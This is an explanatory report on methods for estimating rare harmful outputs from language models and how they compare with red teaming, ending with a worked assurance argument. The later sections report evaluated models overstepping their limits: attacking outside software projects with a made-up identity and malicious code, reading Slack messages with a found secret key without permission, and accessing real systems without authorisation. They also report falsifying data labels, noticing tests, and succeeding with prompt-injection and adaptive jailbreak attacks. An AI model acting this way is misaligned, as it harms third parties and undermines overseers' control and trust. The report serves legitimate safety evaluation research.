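### Editing one reply at a time

Another approach needs no second model. It starts with an ordinary reply and repeatedly edits it towards the rare kind. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrowed this method from physics, where researchers use it to study rare changes in molecules. It works as follows:

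1. Generate a reply and score it.
2. Cut the reply at a random point and let the model write a new ending.
3. Score the new version. Accept or reject it at random, with a probability that favours higher scores.
4. Repeat from step 2 many thousands of times.

The result is a Markov chain, a sequence in which each reply depends only on the one before. Over time, the chain produces replies with probabilities proportional to

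p(y|x) × e^(bφ(y))

where φ(y) is the score and b sets how strongly the chain favours high scores. A larger b reaches rarer replies. The researchers ran chains with many values of b and combined them by reweighting, as in importance sampling.

They tried this on TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on simple children's stories, using the opening of a story about a rhinoceros. Their two scores were the story's probability and a readability index calculated from the length of its words and sentences. On this index, 1 suits children aged five to six and 14 suits university students. A story for small children should almost never reach 14, so stories that did served as a harmless stand-in for unwanted output.

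For comparison, Dorman and colleagues generated 4.2 million stories by ordinary sampling. The Markov chains used about the same number of tokens but produced stories that were orders of magnitude rarer, including many with scores that never appeared in the ordinary sample. The chains also gave much narrower margins of error where ordinary sampling had found only a few examples.

To reduce error, the researchers discarded the first tenth of each chain, which still reflected its starting point, and any chains that had not settled. They then compared the full results with those from the first half of each chain. At the extremes of the distribution, some estimates changed by nearly their full value, so the researchers trust them only to the right order of magnitude. That would still be useful for a safety test, because a risk of one in a million and a risk of one in a billion call for different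 decisions.

The chains also show what the rare outputs are like. Many of the stories with extreme readability scores had long runs of repeated syllables, such as a character's name that went on for dozens of letters. The model gave these texts a surprisingly high probability. Dorman and colleagues point out that a developer could easily block them by limiting repetition, a fix that an estimate of the probability alone would not have suggested.

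Applying the method to harm would be harder. Readability rises gradually, so an edit can move a story a little closer to the target. A yes-or-no harm judge scores both a firm refusal and a reply one sentence away from being dangerous as 0, so the score can't guide the chain toward harmful replies. Dorman and colleagues say such cases need a substitute score that varies smoothly and tracks the real property well. If the substitute doesn't rise as replies get closer to some kinds of harm, the chain may never reach them. The method also takes a lot of computation, with about eight million stories for one prompt and one score.

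### Extrapolating from a less safe model

A developer with an altered model can also blend it with the target in different proportions and measure how the harm rate falls as the target's share grows. Suppose 10% of replies are harmful when the target makes up 40% of the blend, 1% when it makes up 60%, and 0.1% when it makes up 80%. Each step of 20 percentage points divides the rate by ten. If the pattern continues, the rate for the target alone is 0.01%, or one in 10,000. The developer doesn't have to observe harm that rare, because all the measurements come from blends that produce it more often.

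Researchers tested this extrapolation in May 2026 on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They took harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100 and tried to predict which it would comply with at least once in 100,000 replies. The extrapolation separated those requests from the rest as accurately as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many replies, and it did better than importance sampling.

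This test measured whether the method ranks prompts correctly by risk, so the method could pass even if every estimate were ten times too low. The straight-line pattern is also only an observation about one pair of models, and no theory guarantees that it will continue over the last stretch, where nobody can check it.

Extrapolation can miss the same kinds of harm as importance sampling. In the example with two kinds of harm, blending in more of the altered model would make the first kind more common but not the second. The extrapolated estimate would therefore be about 0.00001, missing the other nine-tenths of the risk. Importance sampling would at least be right on average over many runs, but extrapolation is not guaranteed to be.

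### Adding up the possible replies

All the methods so far produce estimates that can be wrong by chance. Other methods work through the possible replies one token at a time and add up their exact probabilities.

The earlier prompt asks for a primary colour, and the model gives probabilities of 0.5 to "red", 0.3 to "blue", 0.19 to "yellow" and 0.01 to everything else. Suppose a rule forbids the word "blue". After checking these probabilities once, the developer knows that at least 30% of replies break the rule. The other replies are unfinished and could still break it, so the upper bound is 100%. The developer then finds that the model stops after "red" 98% of the time, so 49% of all replies are finished and safe, and the upper bound falls to 51%. If the model always stops after "yellow", another 19% are safe, and the true figure is between 30% and 32%.

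Unlike a 95% confidence interval, these bounds are certain for that prompt and that rule.

*BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a practical search that always extends the most probable unfinished reply. The search needs the model's full token probabilities and a rule that can judge partial text. It also assumes that later text cannot undo a violation, so it stops extending a reply once the reply breaks the rule. This assumption suits a rule against revealing an email address, but it is less suited to a rule against misleading advice, because a reply that begins "Double the dose if you feel no effect" might continue "is advice you should never follow".

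The researchers tested 12 open models for leaked email addresses, insecure computer code, agreement with stereotypes and toxic language. Replies were short, with limits of 16 to 48 tokens. A prompt counted as risky for a model if the search proved that at least 10% of the replies broke the rule. For six of the models, they compared the search with a sampling method that had ten times the computing budget:

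| Test | Prompts proved risky by BEAVER | Prompts proved risky by sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked email addresses | 54.5% | 54.7% |
| Insecure code | 25.0% | 8.8% |
| Stereotypes | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| Toxic language | 10.3% | 4.0% |

Suresh and colleagues conclude that sampling is the wrong basis for assessing risk, whatever its budget. Their comparison doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because it used an unusually weak sampling method. That method added up the exact probabilities of the different replies it sampled, and any single long reply has a tiny probability. The budget allowed about 31 replies of 32 tokens each. If 15 of those 31 broke the rule, an ordinary 95% confidence interval would start at about 30%, well above the 10% threshold.

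The search works best when replies are short and the model has few plausible choices. On a set of mathematical problems, it bounded Qwen3-4B's rate of correct answers between 34.3% and 35.6%, using about 25 steps per problem. Sampling with the same kind of guarantee gave a wider range of 34.1% to 43.3%.

The search is much less useful for showing that harm is rare. To save time, it skips very unlikely continuations and treats their probability as unresolved. In the four safety tests, the skipped part averaged between 2% and 8% of the total probability, and the upper bound on harm can't fall below that. By the rule of three, sampling about 40 to 150 replies and finding none harmful would establish the same limits with 95% confidence.

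A low count of risky prompts can also mean that the search ran out of budget. Llama-3.2-3B appeared safest overall, but the search used nearly its whole budget on almost every prompt without reaching a firm answer. Suresh and colleagues suggest that tighter bounds would probably have revealed more risk.

### Searching for a guaranteed minimum

Nazeri and colleagues search the same tree of possible replies, but only for harmful ones. They use the model's internal state to guess which unfinished replies are likely to become harmful, and extend those that are also reasonably probable. When the judge labels a reply harmful, the search adds its exact probability to a running total. Different harmful replies never overlap in the tree, so the total is a lower bound on the true risk. A bad guess slows the search but doesn't invalidate the bound.

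In the four experiments, the search and ordinary sampling each used about 1,000 tokens per setting. Sampling found no harm in any experiment. At temperature 1, with the model choosing from its ten most likely tokens at each step, the search established minimum risks ranging from about two in 100 trillion to four in 10 million. These bounds rise as the search continues.

Sampling gave upper limits on the risk of between 5% and 26%, because 1,000 tokens allowed only about 12 to 70 replies. In the experiment with the highest minimum, the true risk could therefore be from four in 10 million to 5%, a more than 100,000-fold range. More sampling would lower the upper limit, but the search could not, because it does not account for outputs it hasn't explored.

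The certainty also depends on the judge. In three of the experiments, the judge flagged any reply that contained one of three listed words, so a reply that named one of them in a warning would count as harmful. The bound is then a guaranteed minimum for the probability that a reply contains one of those words, which may be higher than the probability that it gives dangerous help.

### Why a lower bound can't show safety

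The methods differ in what they require and in the kind of answer they give:

| Method | What the developer needs | What it gives | What the researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | An altered model, and token probabilities from both models | An estimate | 10,000 ordinary replies per prompt |
| Markov chain sampling (Dorman and colleagues) | A score that changes gradually | An estimate with an approximate margin of error | 4.2 million ordinary replies to one prompt |
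| Extrapolation between two models | An altered model, and blends of it with the target | An estimate | 100,000 ordinary replies per prompt |
| Search by probability (Suresh and colleagues) | Token probabilities and a rule for partial text | Certain lower and upper bounds | Sampling with ten times the budget |
| Search for harm (Nazeri and colleagues) | Token probabilities, internal states and a rule for partial text | A certain lower bound | Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens |

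A lower bound can prove that a prompt is too dangerous. Suppose a developer will accept at most one harmful reply in 10 million to a certain prompt. If a search proves that the risk is at least four in 10 million, the model fails, because exploring the remaining replies cannot lower that bound.

But a lower bound of zero, or one in a trillion, does not show that the model passes, because the search may have missed harmful replies. To support a claim of safety, the developer needs an upper bound below the limit, and an upper bound has to account for every reply the model could give, including those nobody has seen.

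Adding up the probabilities of safe replies could in principle put an upper limit on the probability of harm, but this is impractical for long replies. If a model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.9 at every step, its most likely reply has a probability of about 19% at 16 tokens but only about 0.003% at 100 tokens. A search would have to complete an enormous number of 100-token replies before the unexplored remainder fell below one in 10 million.

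Importance sampling could provide an upper bound if the developer knew the largest possible weight. If no harmful reply had a weight above W, then

r(x) ≤ W × (the second model's harm rate)

If every harmful reply were at least 1,000 times as likely in the second model as in the target, the target's risk could not exceed one in 1,000. But this condition must hold for every possible harmful reply, and in the example with two kinds of harm, it fails for the kind that never appears in the sample.

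The developer can cap the weights at 2 by taking half the draws from the target itself. This removes the wildly high estimates, but harm that the second model avoids can then appear only in the target's half of the draws. In the worst case, the guarantee is no better than ordinary sampling with half as many replies. To support an upper limit of one in 10 million on the harm rate for one wording of one prompt, the developer would still need about 30 million clean replies from the target.

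## Can tests on a few thousand prompts predict the worst of millions?

A developer who can estimate the risk of one prompt can do the same for a few thousand, but users will send millions, and the riskiest of those will probably be worse than any in the test. Jones and colleagues try to forecast how much worse. They measure how quickly risk rises among the riskiest test prompts, then assume that the rise continues in larger sets of prompts.

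### Three ways for extremes to grow

The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Engineers use it, for example, to estimate the worst flood in 1,000 years from a few decades of records. Its central theorem concerns the highest of many independent values. As the number of values grows, the distribution of the highest one (suitably rescaled) can settle into only three shapes, if it settles at all. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) matches them to three kinds of tail:

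- With an exponential tail (the Gumbel shape), each tenfold increase in the sample raises the highest value by about the same amount.
- With a heavy tail (Fréchet), each tenfold increase raises it by more than the last one did.
- With a bounded tail (Weibull), the increases shrink as the highest value approaches a ceiling.

The theorem does not determine which shape fits the risks of a language model's prompts. Jones and colleagues assume the first, by analogy with training, where a model's error falls in a regular pattern as developers add computation. Training and trying more prompts are both kinds of search, so the highest risk might rise in a similar pattern. They offer this as intuition, and the case for the method depends on how well it forecasts.

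### From ten prompts to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Draw m test prompts and estimate the prompt risk, r, of each.
2. Convert each risk to a score, −ln(−ln r). Risks lie between 0 and 1 and are often minute, while the score can take any value and rises with the risk.
3. Take the ten highest scores and give each a rank frequency, which estimates the share of all prompts that score at least as high. For the i-th highest score, it is i/(m + 1).
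4. Fit a straight line, ln(rank frequency) = a × score + b, through the ten points.
5. Extend the line to a frequency of one in n, where n is the number of prompts expected in use.

The original paper does not give the formula for rank frequency. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) works it out from the points on one of the original paper's graphs.

The worst of n prompts should have roughly the score that one prompt in n reaches. Putting 1/n into the line gives

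ln(1/n) = a × score + b

Since ln(1/n) is −ln n, the forecast is

score = −(ln n + b) / a

Jones and colleagues print a minus sign before b, which appears to be a slip. Schwarzer and Niekum give the version above.

Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts finds that the riskiest has a risk of one in 100 million (10⁻⁸), the tenth riskiest has a risk of 10⁻¹⁶, and all ten points lie on a line. The line then has a = −3.32 and b = −16.59. For a million prompts, the forecast score is

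−(13.82 − 16.59) / (−3.32) = −0.83

which converts back to a risk of about 10%. With the printed sign, the formula would give a risk above 99.9% even for the worst of the 1,000 test prompts, whose measured risk was one in 100 million.

| Number of prompts | Score of the worst | Risk of the worst |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3.61 | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 1,000 (the test) | −2.91 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 10,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
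| 100,000 | −1.53 | 1% |
| 1 million | −0.83 | 10% |

The exponent halves with every tenfold increase in prompts, from 16 to 8 to 4 to 2 to 1. Other models would have a different factor, but the method always assumes that the factor stays the same from one tenfold increase to the next.

We can also use the line to estimate the overall risk across many uses. If it held for every prompt in the example, the average harm rate would be about one in 1.75 million. A million uses would have about a 44% chance of producing at least one harmful output, even though the worst prompt would typically produce harm only one time in ten.

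### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. These models date from 2024, so the results are better evidence about the method than about any model in use today. They chose 19 chemical and biological hazards and had another model write 100,000 prompts for each, all designed to extract dangerous information. With so many prompts, they could compare each forecast with the highest risk they measured.

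Measuring the true risk of every prompt would have been too expensive, so they used three substitutes:

- the probability that the model writes one particular harmful sentence
- the probability of one key word in that sentence, given the prompt and the words before it
- the share of sampled replies that contain the key word anywhere

The first two probabilities take little compute to calculate because one pass through the model gives them exactly. But the first can be far below the true risk, because a model can word the same instructions in many other ways. The second is realistic only if an attacker can write the start of the model's reply. The third is closest to what a developer wants to know, although it counts any reply with the key word, even a useless one.

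The main test used the first substitute, with 100 to 1,000 test prompts and 10,000 to 90,000 prompts in simulated use. For comparison, the researchers also fitted a log-normal distribution, which extrapolates from the average and spread of all the test scores instead of the top ten:

| | Line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

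An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. The line came within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the other 28% of its forecasts must have missed by a factor of about 2,500 or more on average. Some of these misses matter little, because many of the risks were so small that even a thousandfold error would leave them negligible. Larger tests cut the line's average error from 2.0 powers of ten with 100 test prompts to 1.3 with 1,000, but barely improved the log-normal fit. Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

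The researchers also forecast how many prompts would exceed a given risk, such as 50%, when too few test prompts did so to measure. The line's advantage was greater here, with an average error of 0.8 powers of ten, compared with 3.7 for the log-normal fit. For aggregate risk over as many as 500,000 uses, the errors were 1.3 for the line and 2.5 for the log-normal fit.

A smaller experiment used the third substitute, sampling 100 or 500 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts. The forecasts had an average error of 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5. The error was 0.47 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3, when the worst prompt in use was assumed to be no riskier than the worst in the test. These forecasts were easier because they covered at most 10,000 prompts and the highest risks were large enough to measure by sampling.

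The researchers also tried the method without attackers. They wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about gaining power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The method's forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. When they combined several questions into one measure, the two methods did about equally well.

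None of these experiments went beyond a thousandfold increase in prompts. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions, since that requires only a slightly longer line on a logarithmic graph. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase, and the further the line is extended, the more a small error in its slope throws off the forecast.

### Tests on newer models

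Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on eleven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, using about 85,600 real WildChat prompts with a toxicity label. They defined risk as the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for all eleven models at some of the deployment sizes tried. At the size where each model's forecast did worst, the true highest risk was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model, with Gemma 3 models at both extremes. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

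These factors overstate the usual error, because they come from each model's worst case and from tests less than half the size of the smallest that Jones and colleagues used. In a separate analysis of a harmful-word score, forecasts for ten times as many prompts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 25,000, so a developer cannot correct the forecast by always raising it.

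Some error would remain even if the tail were perfectly straight. The method assumes that one prompt in 1,001 would reach the highest of 1,000 test scores, but the true rate could by chance be one in 300 or one in 5,000. Schwarzer and Niekum show that this assumption usually makes the forecast too high. With 44 test prompts and 891 in use, the average forecast would match the worst score expected from about 2,400 prompts. This may partly explain why only 34% of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low, when an unbiased method would have been too low about half the time.

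Eshra and colleagues search for rarer prompts in stages instead of extending a line, much as multilevel splitting does for rare tokens. In each round, they keep the prompts that drew the most severe responses and make small random changes to the numbers that generated those prompts.

They applied this to ten open models and to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. For the two commercial models, they measured only excessively long replies, which waste computing power. The estimates varied substantially with the rule for generating prompts. Like Markov chain sampling, the method needs a score that rises gradually.

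### Rewording the same request

A forecast also depends on the wording of the test prompts. In the rewording experiment by Angell and colleagues, which covered 25 new versions of each of 309 harmful requests, one request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes:

| Model | Risk with the original wording | Risk with the worst rewording | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 | 200,000-fold |
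| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 | 2 million-fold |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 | 2,000-fold |

The worst rewording for both Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-7B was a short question about how to spread such beliefs "most potently". A test that uses only one wording per request could therefore miss most of the danger in those requests.

Although a single wording is a poor guide, many wordings together can be a good one. Angell and colleagues put 30% of the 7,725 rewordings in a test set and used it to predict the worst risk among the rest. If F(t) is the share of prompts with a risk of at most t, then the probability that the worst of n prompts exceeds t is

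1 − F(t)ⁿ

For example, if 5 of 2,300 test prompts have a risk above 10%, there is about an 89% chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts will too. The predictions closely matched the results for the remaining rewordings.

This was a much easier task than forecasting the worst of millions. The researchers split the rewordings at random, so each request had only about a one in 7,500 chance of having none of its 25 versions in the test set, and the predictions were for new wordings of familiar requests. The formula also uses only risks seen in the test, so it assigns zero probability to a prompt riskier than the worst one tested. Predicting higher risks requires an assumption about the tail, such as the straight line.

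Angell and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by using importance sampling in place of the single-sentence substitute. The forecast would then start from estimates of harmful replies in general, but it would still omit any kind of harm that importance sampling missed.

### Where the assumptions can fail

The forecast assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts the model receives in use. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when this assumption fails, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model. Replaying recent conversations, as Williams and colleagues do, makes the assumption more plausible for ordinary use. Schwarzer and Niekum measured the effect of a mismatch using a game in which a model must keep a password secret. When they tested only the mildest family of attacks and forecast the results of the others, the average squared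 error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also prove that two prompt distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have worst cases that differ by an arbitrarily large amount, given enough prompts. A developer could therefore confirm that test prompts closely resemble real ones overall and still forecast the worst cases incorrectly.

The tail must also stay straight far beyond the test. In the worked example, the exponent halved with each tenfold increase in prompts. If that factor instead drifted from 0.5 in the test to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 over the next three increases, the worst of a million prompts would have a risk of 0.2% rather than 10%. If it drifted to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the risk would be 64%. Ten noisy points from a single test cannot rule out either possibility.

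A tail can belong to the right family without being a straight line, as the normal distribution does in the Gumbel family. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* proposes relying on a fitted tail's shape only after checking how well it matches the data and whether the result holds when the tail starts at a different point. For this forecast, a developer could refit the line to the top 20 or 50 scores. Using more scores reduces noise but includes more ordinary prompts, which may follow a different pattern.

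Finally, the method assumes independent prompts. If a test contains 40 requests with 25 wordings each, the ten highest scores could all come from one request, and the line would describe how risk varies with the wording of that request. Prompts aren't independent in use either, because people copy each other. In the worked example, a million independent prompts would produce fewer than one harmful output on average. But if someone found the prompt with a 10% risk and 1,000 others tried it, they would get about 100 harmful outputs.

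### A trigger phrase that the test misses

A rare trigger can make the forecast wrong even when the test prompts come from the right distribution. Suppose a model seems extremely safe. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the riskiest has a risk of 10⁻⁴⁰ and the tenth riskiest 10⁻⁵⁰, so the exponent shrinks by a fifth with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The forecast for the worst of a million prompts is about 3 × 10⁻²¹, or practically zero.

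But one prompt in 100,000 contains a certain phrase, perhaps an unusual product code, and the model answers 90% of those prompts harmfully. A million prompts will include about ten with the phrase:

| In a million prompts | Forecast | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Highest prompt risk | 3 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.9 |
| Expected harmful outputs | practically 0 | 9 |

If a trigger appears in a share ε of prompts, the probability that a test of m prompts misses it and n prompts in use include it is

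(1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]

Here that is about 99%. The forecast would be wrong even if the ten highest scores lay exactly on a straight line, because ordinary prompts carry no information about the trigger.

The developer would need about 300,000 test prompts for a 95% chance of including even one with the phrase. This is the rule of three again, so for an isolated trigger the forecast needs as many prompts as ordinary sampling. If the test did include such a prompt, its score would be far above the other nine. The developer should then investigate that prompt instead of drawing a line through all ten points, which would describe neither the trigger nor the ordinary prompts. A staged search like Eshra and colleagues' could also miss the trigger if prompts that nearly contain the phrase are no riskier than any others.

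### Training a model to be easier to forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecasting method can solve this problem if risks on common prompts reveal little about risks on rare ones. They propose changing the model instead. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, use the test set to forecast the worst risks in the deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

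They tried this in the password game with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. About 0.3% of the prompts were unusually strong attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually had none and a deployment set of 891 usually had at least one. Training cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold on passwords the model had not seen. It also lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude.

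Such training can go wrong. In one run without the usual safeguards, the forecast became more accurate, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. In the first runs on WildChat prompts, the models' replies collapsed, often into strings of asterisks. A gentler version of the training kept the replies normal and cut the squared error to about a third. All the models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the language model experiments scored only the first word or token of a reply.

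The training set also has to contain the rare, risky prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the trained models only on kinds of prompt used in training. A developer who does not know about a trigger phrase could include it only by luck.

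## What can a map of outputs add to red teaming when a release is decided?

People who search for a trigger phrase may find it even when random sampling would miss it. Developers put much of their effort before a release into such searches, and the safety documents they published in 2026 describe the methods and results.

### How developers attack their own models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model in September, covers several kinds of attack. In the simplest, OpenAI sent the model a fixed set of prompts that attacker programs had written to defeat earlier OpenAI models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker program that was not used in Astra's training. These prompts tested whether the model's resistance carried over to unfamiliar attacks.

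Other attackers read each reply, adapt their approach and try again over several turns. OpenAI scores these tests over a set number of attempts, n, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A model that resists 99.9% of attempts would pass a test of 1,000 independent attempts only about 37% of the time.

Gray Swan, a company that builds attack tools, tested Astra against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads while working for someone else. With 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks had an estimated success rate of 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It is hard to tell from these figures how often an attacker would succeed with more attempts. If every attempt in every scenario had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.6%, and an attacker with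 100 attempts would succeed 45% of the time. If attacks always worked in 8.5% of the scenarios and never worked in the rest, 100 attempts would succeed no more often than one. OpenAI also plotted results for one and ten attempts, which helps to distinguish these cases, but it plotted none for more than 15.

Official evaluators look for particular dangers. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects, for example by inventing an identity and contributing malicious code, in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet and in two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000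 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100.

These results prove that the failures exist. Astra ignored an explicit limit in two of 500 runs. But that 0.4% rate applies to a situation the institute designed as a temptation, and nobody knows how often users create a similar one.

A test without failures proves even less. OpenAI planted decoy targets in some very difficult hacking exercises. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use, and Astra did cross a different boundary in the institute's exercises. In Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at one effort level, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's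 alignment.

### The average prompt and the worst one

Output mapping, in the sense of sampling a model's replies to realistic prompts and measuring them, differs from red teaming in what it can answer and what it costs:

| | Red teaming | Output mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Can someone make the model cause this harm? | How often will the model cause it in ordinary use? |
| Prompts used | Those most likely to work | Those that resemble real use |
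| Main cost | Skilled attackers and attack programs | Millions of replies, and people to check the flagged ones |
| If attackers adapt | Testers can adapt too, within their budget | The estimate goes out of date |

A map estimates the average harm rate over prompts, while an attacker looks for the prompt with the highest risk. The average puts almost no limit on that risk, because the worst prompt can have a probability close to zero in the prompt distribution.

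Suppose a model produces a harmful output about once per million ordinary prompts, but one strange prompt produces one a fifth of the time. Hardly anyone sends that prompt, so it barely affects the average. Someone who finds it needs about five attempts to get a harmful output and has an 89% chance of getting one within ten, while an ordinary user would have to send about a million prompts. At a million uses a day, the model produces about one harmful output a day until the strange prompt becomes public. The daily total then doubles if five people a day try the prompt once each, and rises to about 2,000 if 10,000 people do.

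Fixed sets of attacks go out of date as well. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. A red team's results therefore show what future attackers could do only to the extent that the team works as hard as they will and knows as much about the defences.

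The costs of mapping and red teaming also grow differently. If generating and judging one reply costs a cent, 90 million replies cost $900,000, which a large developer can afford. With one false alarm per 1,000 replies, people would then have to check 90,000 flags, which would take about 1,500 hours at a minute each. A red team needs far fewer replies, but doubling its budget doesn't reliably double what it finds, and nobody can calculate how much more searching would be enough.

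### Which failures each method is good at finding

There is a strong case for putting red teaming first when a single successful attack could be catastrophic. Someone trying to build a weapon will not send average prompts, so a low average rate of harmful outputs offers little reassurance. A successful attack also gives the developer a specific failure to fix, whereas an estimated rate may come without an example. Testers can also give themselves advantages that real attackers lack. OpenAI attacks the main model without the filters that protect the released product, so a model that resists those attacks has some safety margin.

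The case for mapping is that a model can produce harmful outputs for people who aren't attacking it. A red team that spends its time on jailbreaks may never ask about a child's dose of paracetamol, and ordinary tasks can go wrong in ways that testers didn't think to look for. When OpenAI simulated Astra's work on coding tasks from OpenAI staff, a user asked the model to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. Nobody had tried to provoke this. The simulation also showed that Astra searched for credentials more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, even though its serious misbehaviour had fallen by about half overall.

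Whether to give more weight to the map or to red teaming therefore depends on who has to act for the harm to occur. Bad medical advice and careless actions by agents need only an ordinary user, so their frequency matters, and a map can estimate it. Help with a biological weapon needs a user who wants it, so what matters is how hard that person must work and what other obstacles they face. Grids of attack prompts combine a red team's search with a map's layout, but they don't provide the missing frequencies.

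### A worked assurance argument

Suppose a developer's assurance argument is that a model used a million times a day will produce no more than one harmful output a month on average. The model is used about 30 million times a month, so the harm rate must be at most one in 30 million. By the rule of three, 90 million samples with no harmful outputs would support this with 95% confidence.

That calculation is only as good as five assumptions:

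| Assumption | Evidence for it | What an error would do |
|---|---|---|
| The test prompts resemble real use | Replays of recent conversations, and checks of earlier predictions against real use | A true rate five times the estimate could mean five harmful outputs a month |
| The judge catches every harmful output | Known harmful examples hidden among the samples | A judge that catches 60% raises the requirement to 150 million samples |
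| The samples are independent | One reply each to randomly chosen conversations | With ten replies per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, 90 million samples count as 16 million |
| The released system is the one tested | Records of the model version, instructions, settings and filters | A change restarts the count |
| Attackers do not adapt | None from sampling, some from red teaming | Five tries a month of a prompt that works one time in five use up the whole allowance |

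Nobody has checked whether replaying realistic prompts is as accurate for harms as rare as one in 30 million as it is for more common ones. Williams and colleagues tested their predictions mostly on far higher rates, and even a replay 70 times as large as theirs would only just reach 90 million conversations.

An episode at Anthropic shows how the judge can fail. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which its Claude models might have reached the internet, and found three incidents of unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, staff came across a batch of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass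 flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

So a large developer can search more transcripts than the worked argument requires. But the first step of this search was unusually easy because internet access leaves recognisable traces in a transcript, which dangerous advice often doesn't.

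The same incidents show why the claim must state which uses it covers. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of one in 120 million, well within the developer's limit. Three in 141,000 is one in 47,000, more than 600 times the limit. Both rates are correct, but all four incidents occurred in exercises from one outside partner, where a configuration mistake had connected the model to the internet. Averaging over hundreds of millions of unrelated transcripts hides most of that danger.

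Keeping the tested system unchanged takes more than freezing one set of model weights. In Claude Fable 5, for example, Anthropic used classifiers (programs that sort requests or replies into categories) to detect cybersecurity work and pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8. A test of Fable 5's weights alone would not measure what users received. Anthropic also releases some models in two forms. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with different levels of safeguards. The two forms have different users and filters, so each needs its own estimate.

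### What the other safeguards must carry

The fifth assumption, that attackers won't adapt, is false for any widely used model. The developer has to replace it with a separate argument about attacks. One way is to split the monthly allowance evenly between ordinary use and attackers. The limit for ordinary use is then one harmful output in 60 million uses, and showing that the model meets it takes 180 million samples with no harmful outputs.

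For the attackers' half, the expected number of harmful outputs a month is

attempts × success rate × share of harmful replies that the filter misses

Suppose a red team has found a prompt that gets a harmful reply one time in five, and the developer expects 1,000 attempts a month with prompts about as effective. The model would produce about 200 harmful replies a month. To keep the number that reach users at 0.5 a month, a filter would have to stop all but one in 400.

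A developer can test that. If the filter catches all of 1,200 harmful replies, the rule of three puts its miss rate below one in 400. This test needs far fewer than 180 million samples because every sample in it is harmful. But the replies have to come from attackers who can see when the filter blocks them and change their approach, or the test will repeat the mistake of the fixed attack set. The estimate of 1,000 attempts also needs support from records of past attacks, and the actual number could rise quickly if a jailbreak spread.

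The filter can also reduce the testing needed for ordinary use. If it catches all of 300 harmful replies of the kinds ordinary users might receive, it probably misses no more than 1% of such replies. The model's own harm rate then needs to be no higher than one in 600,000, and 1.8 million clean samples would be enough to show that, compared with 180 million without the filter. Each of the two limits has 95% confidence, so the developer can be at least 90% confident that both hold.

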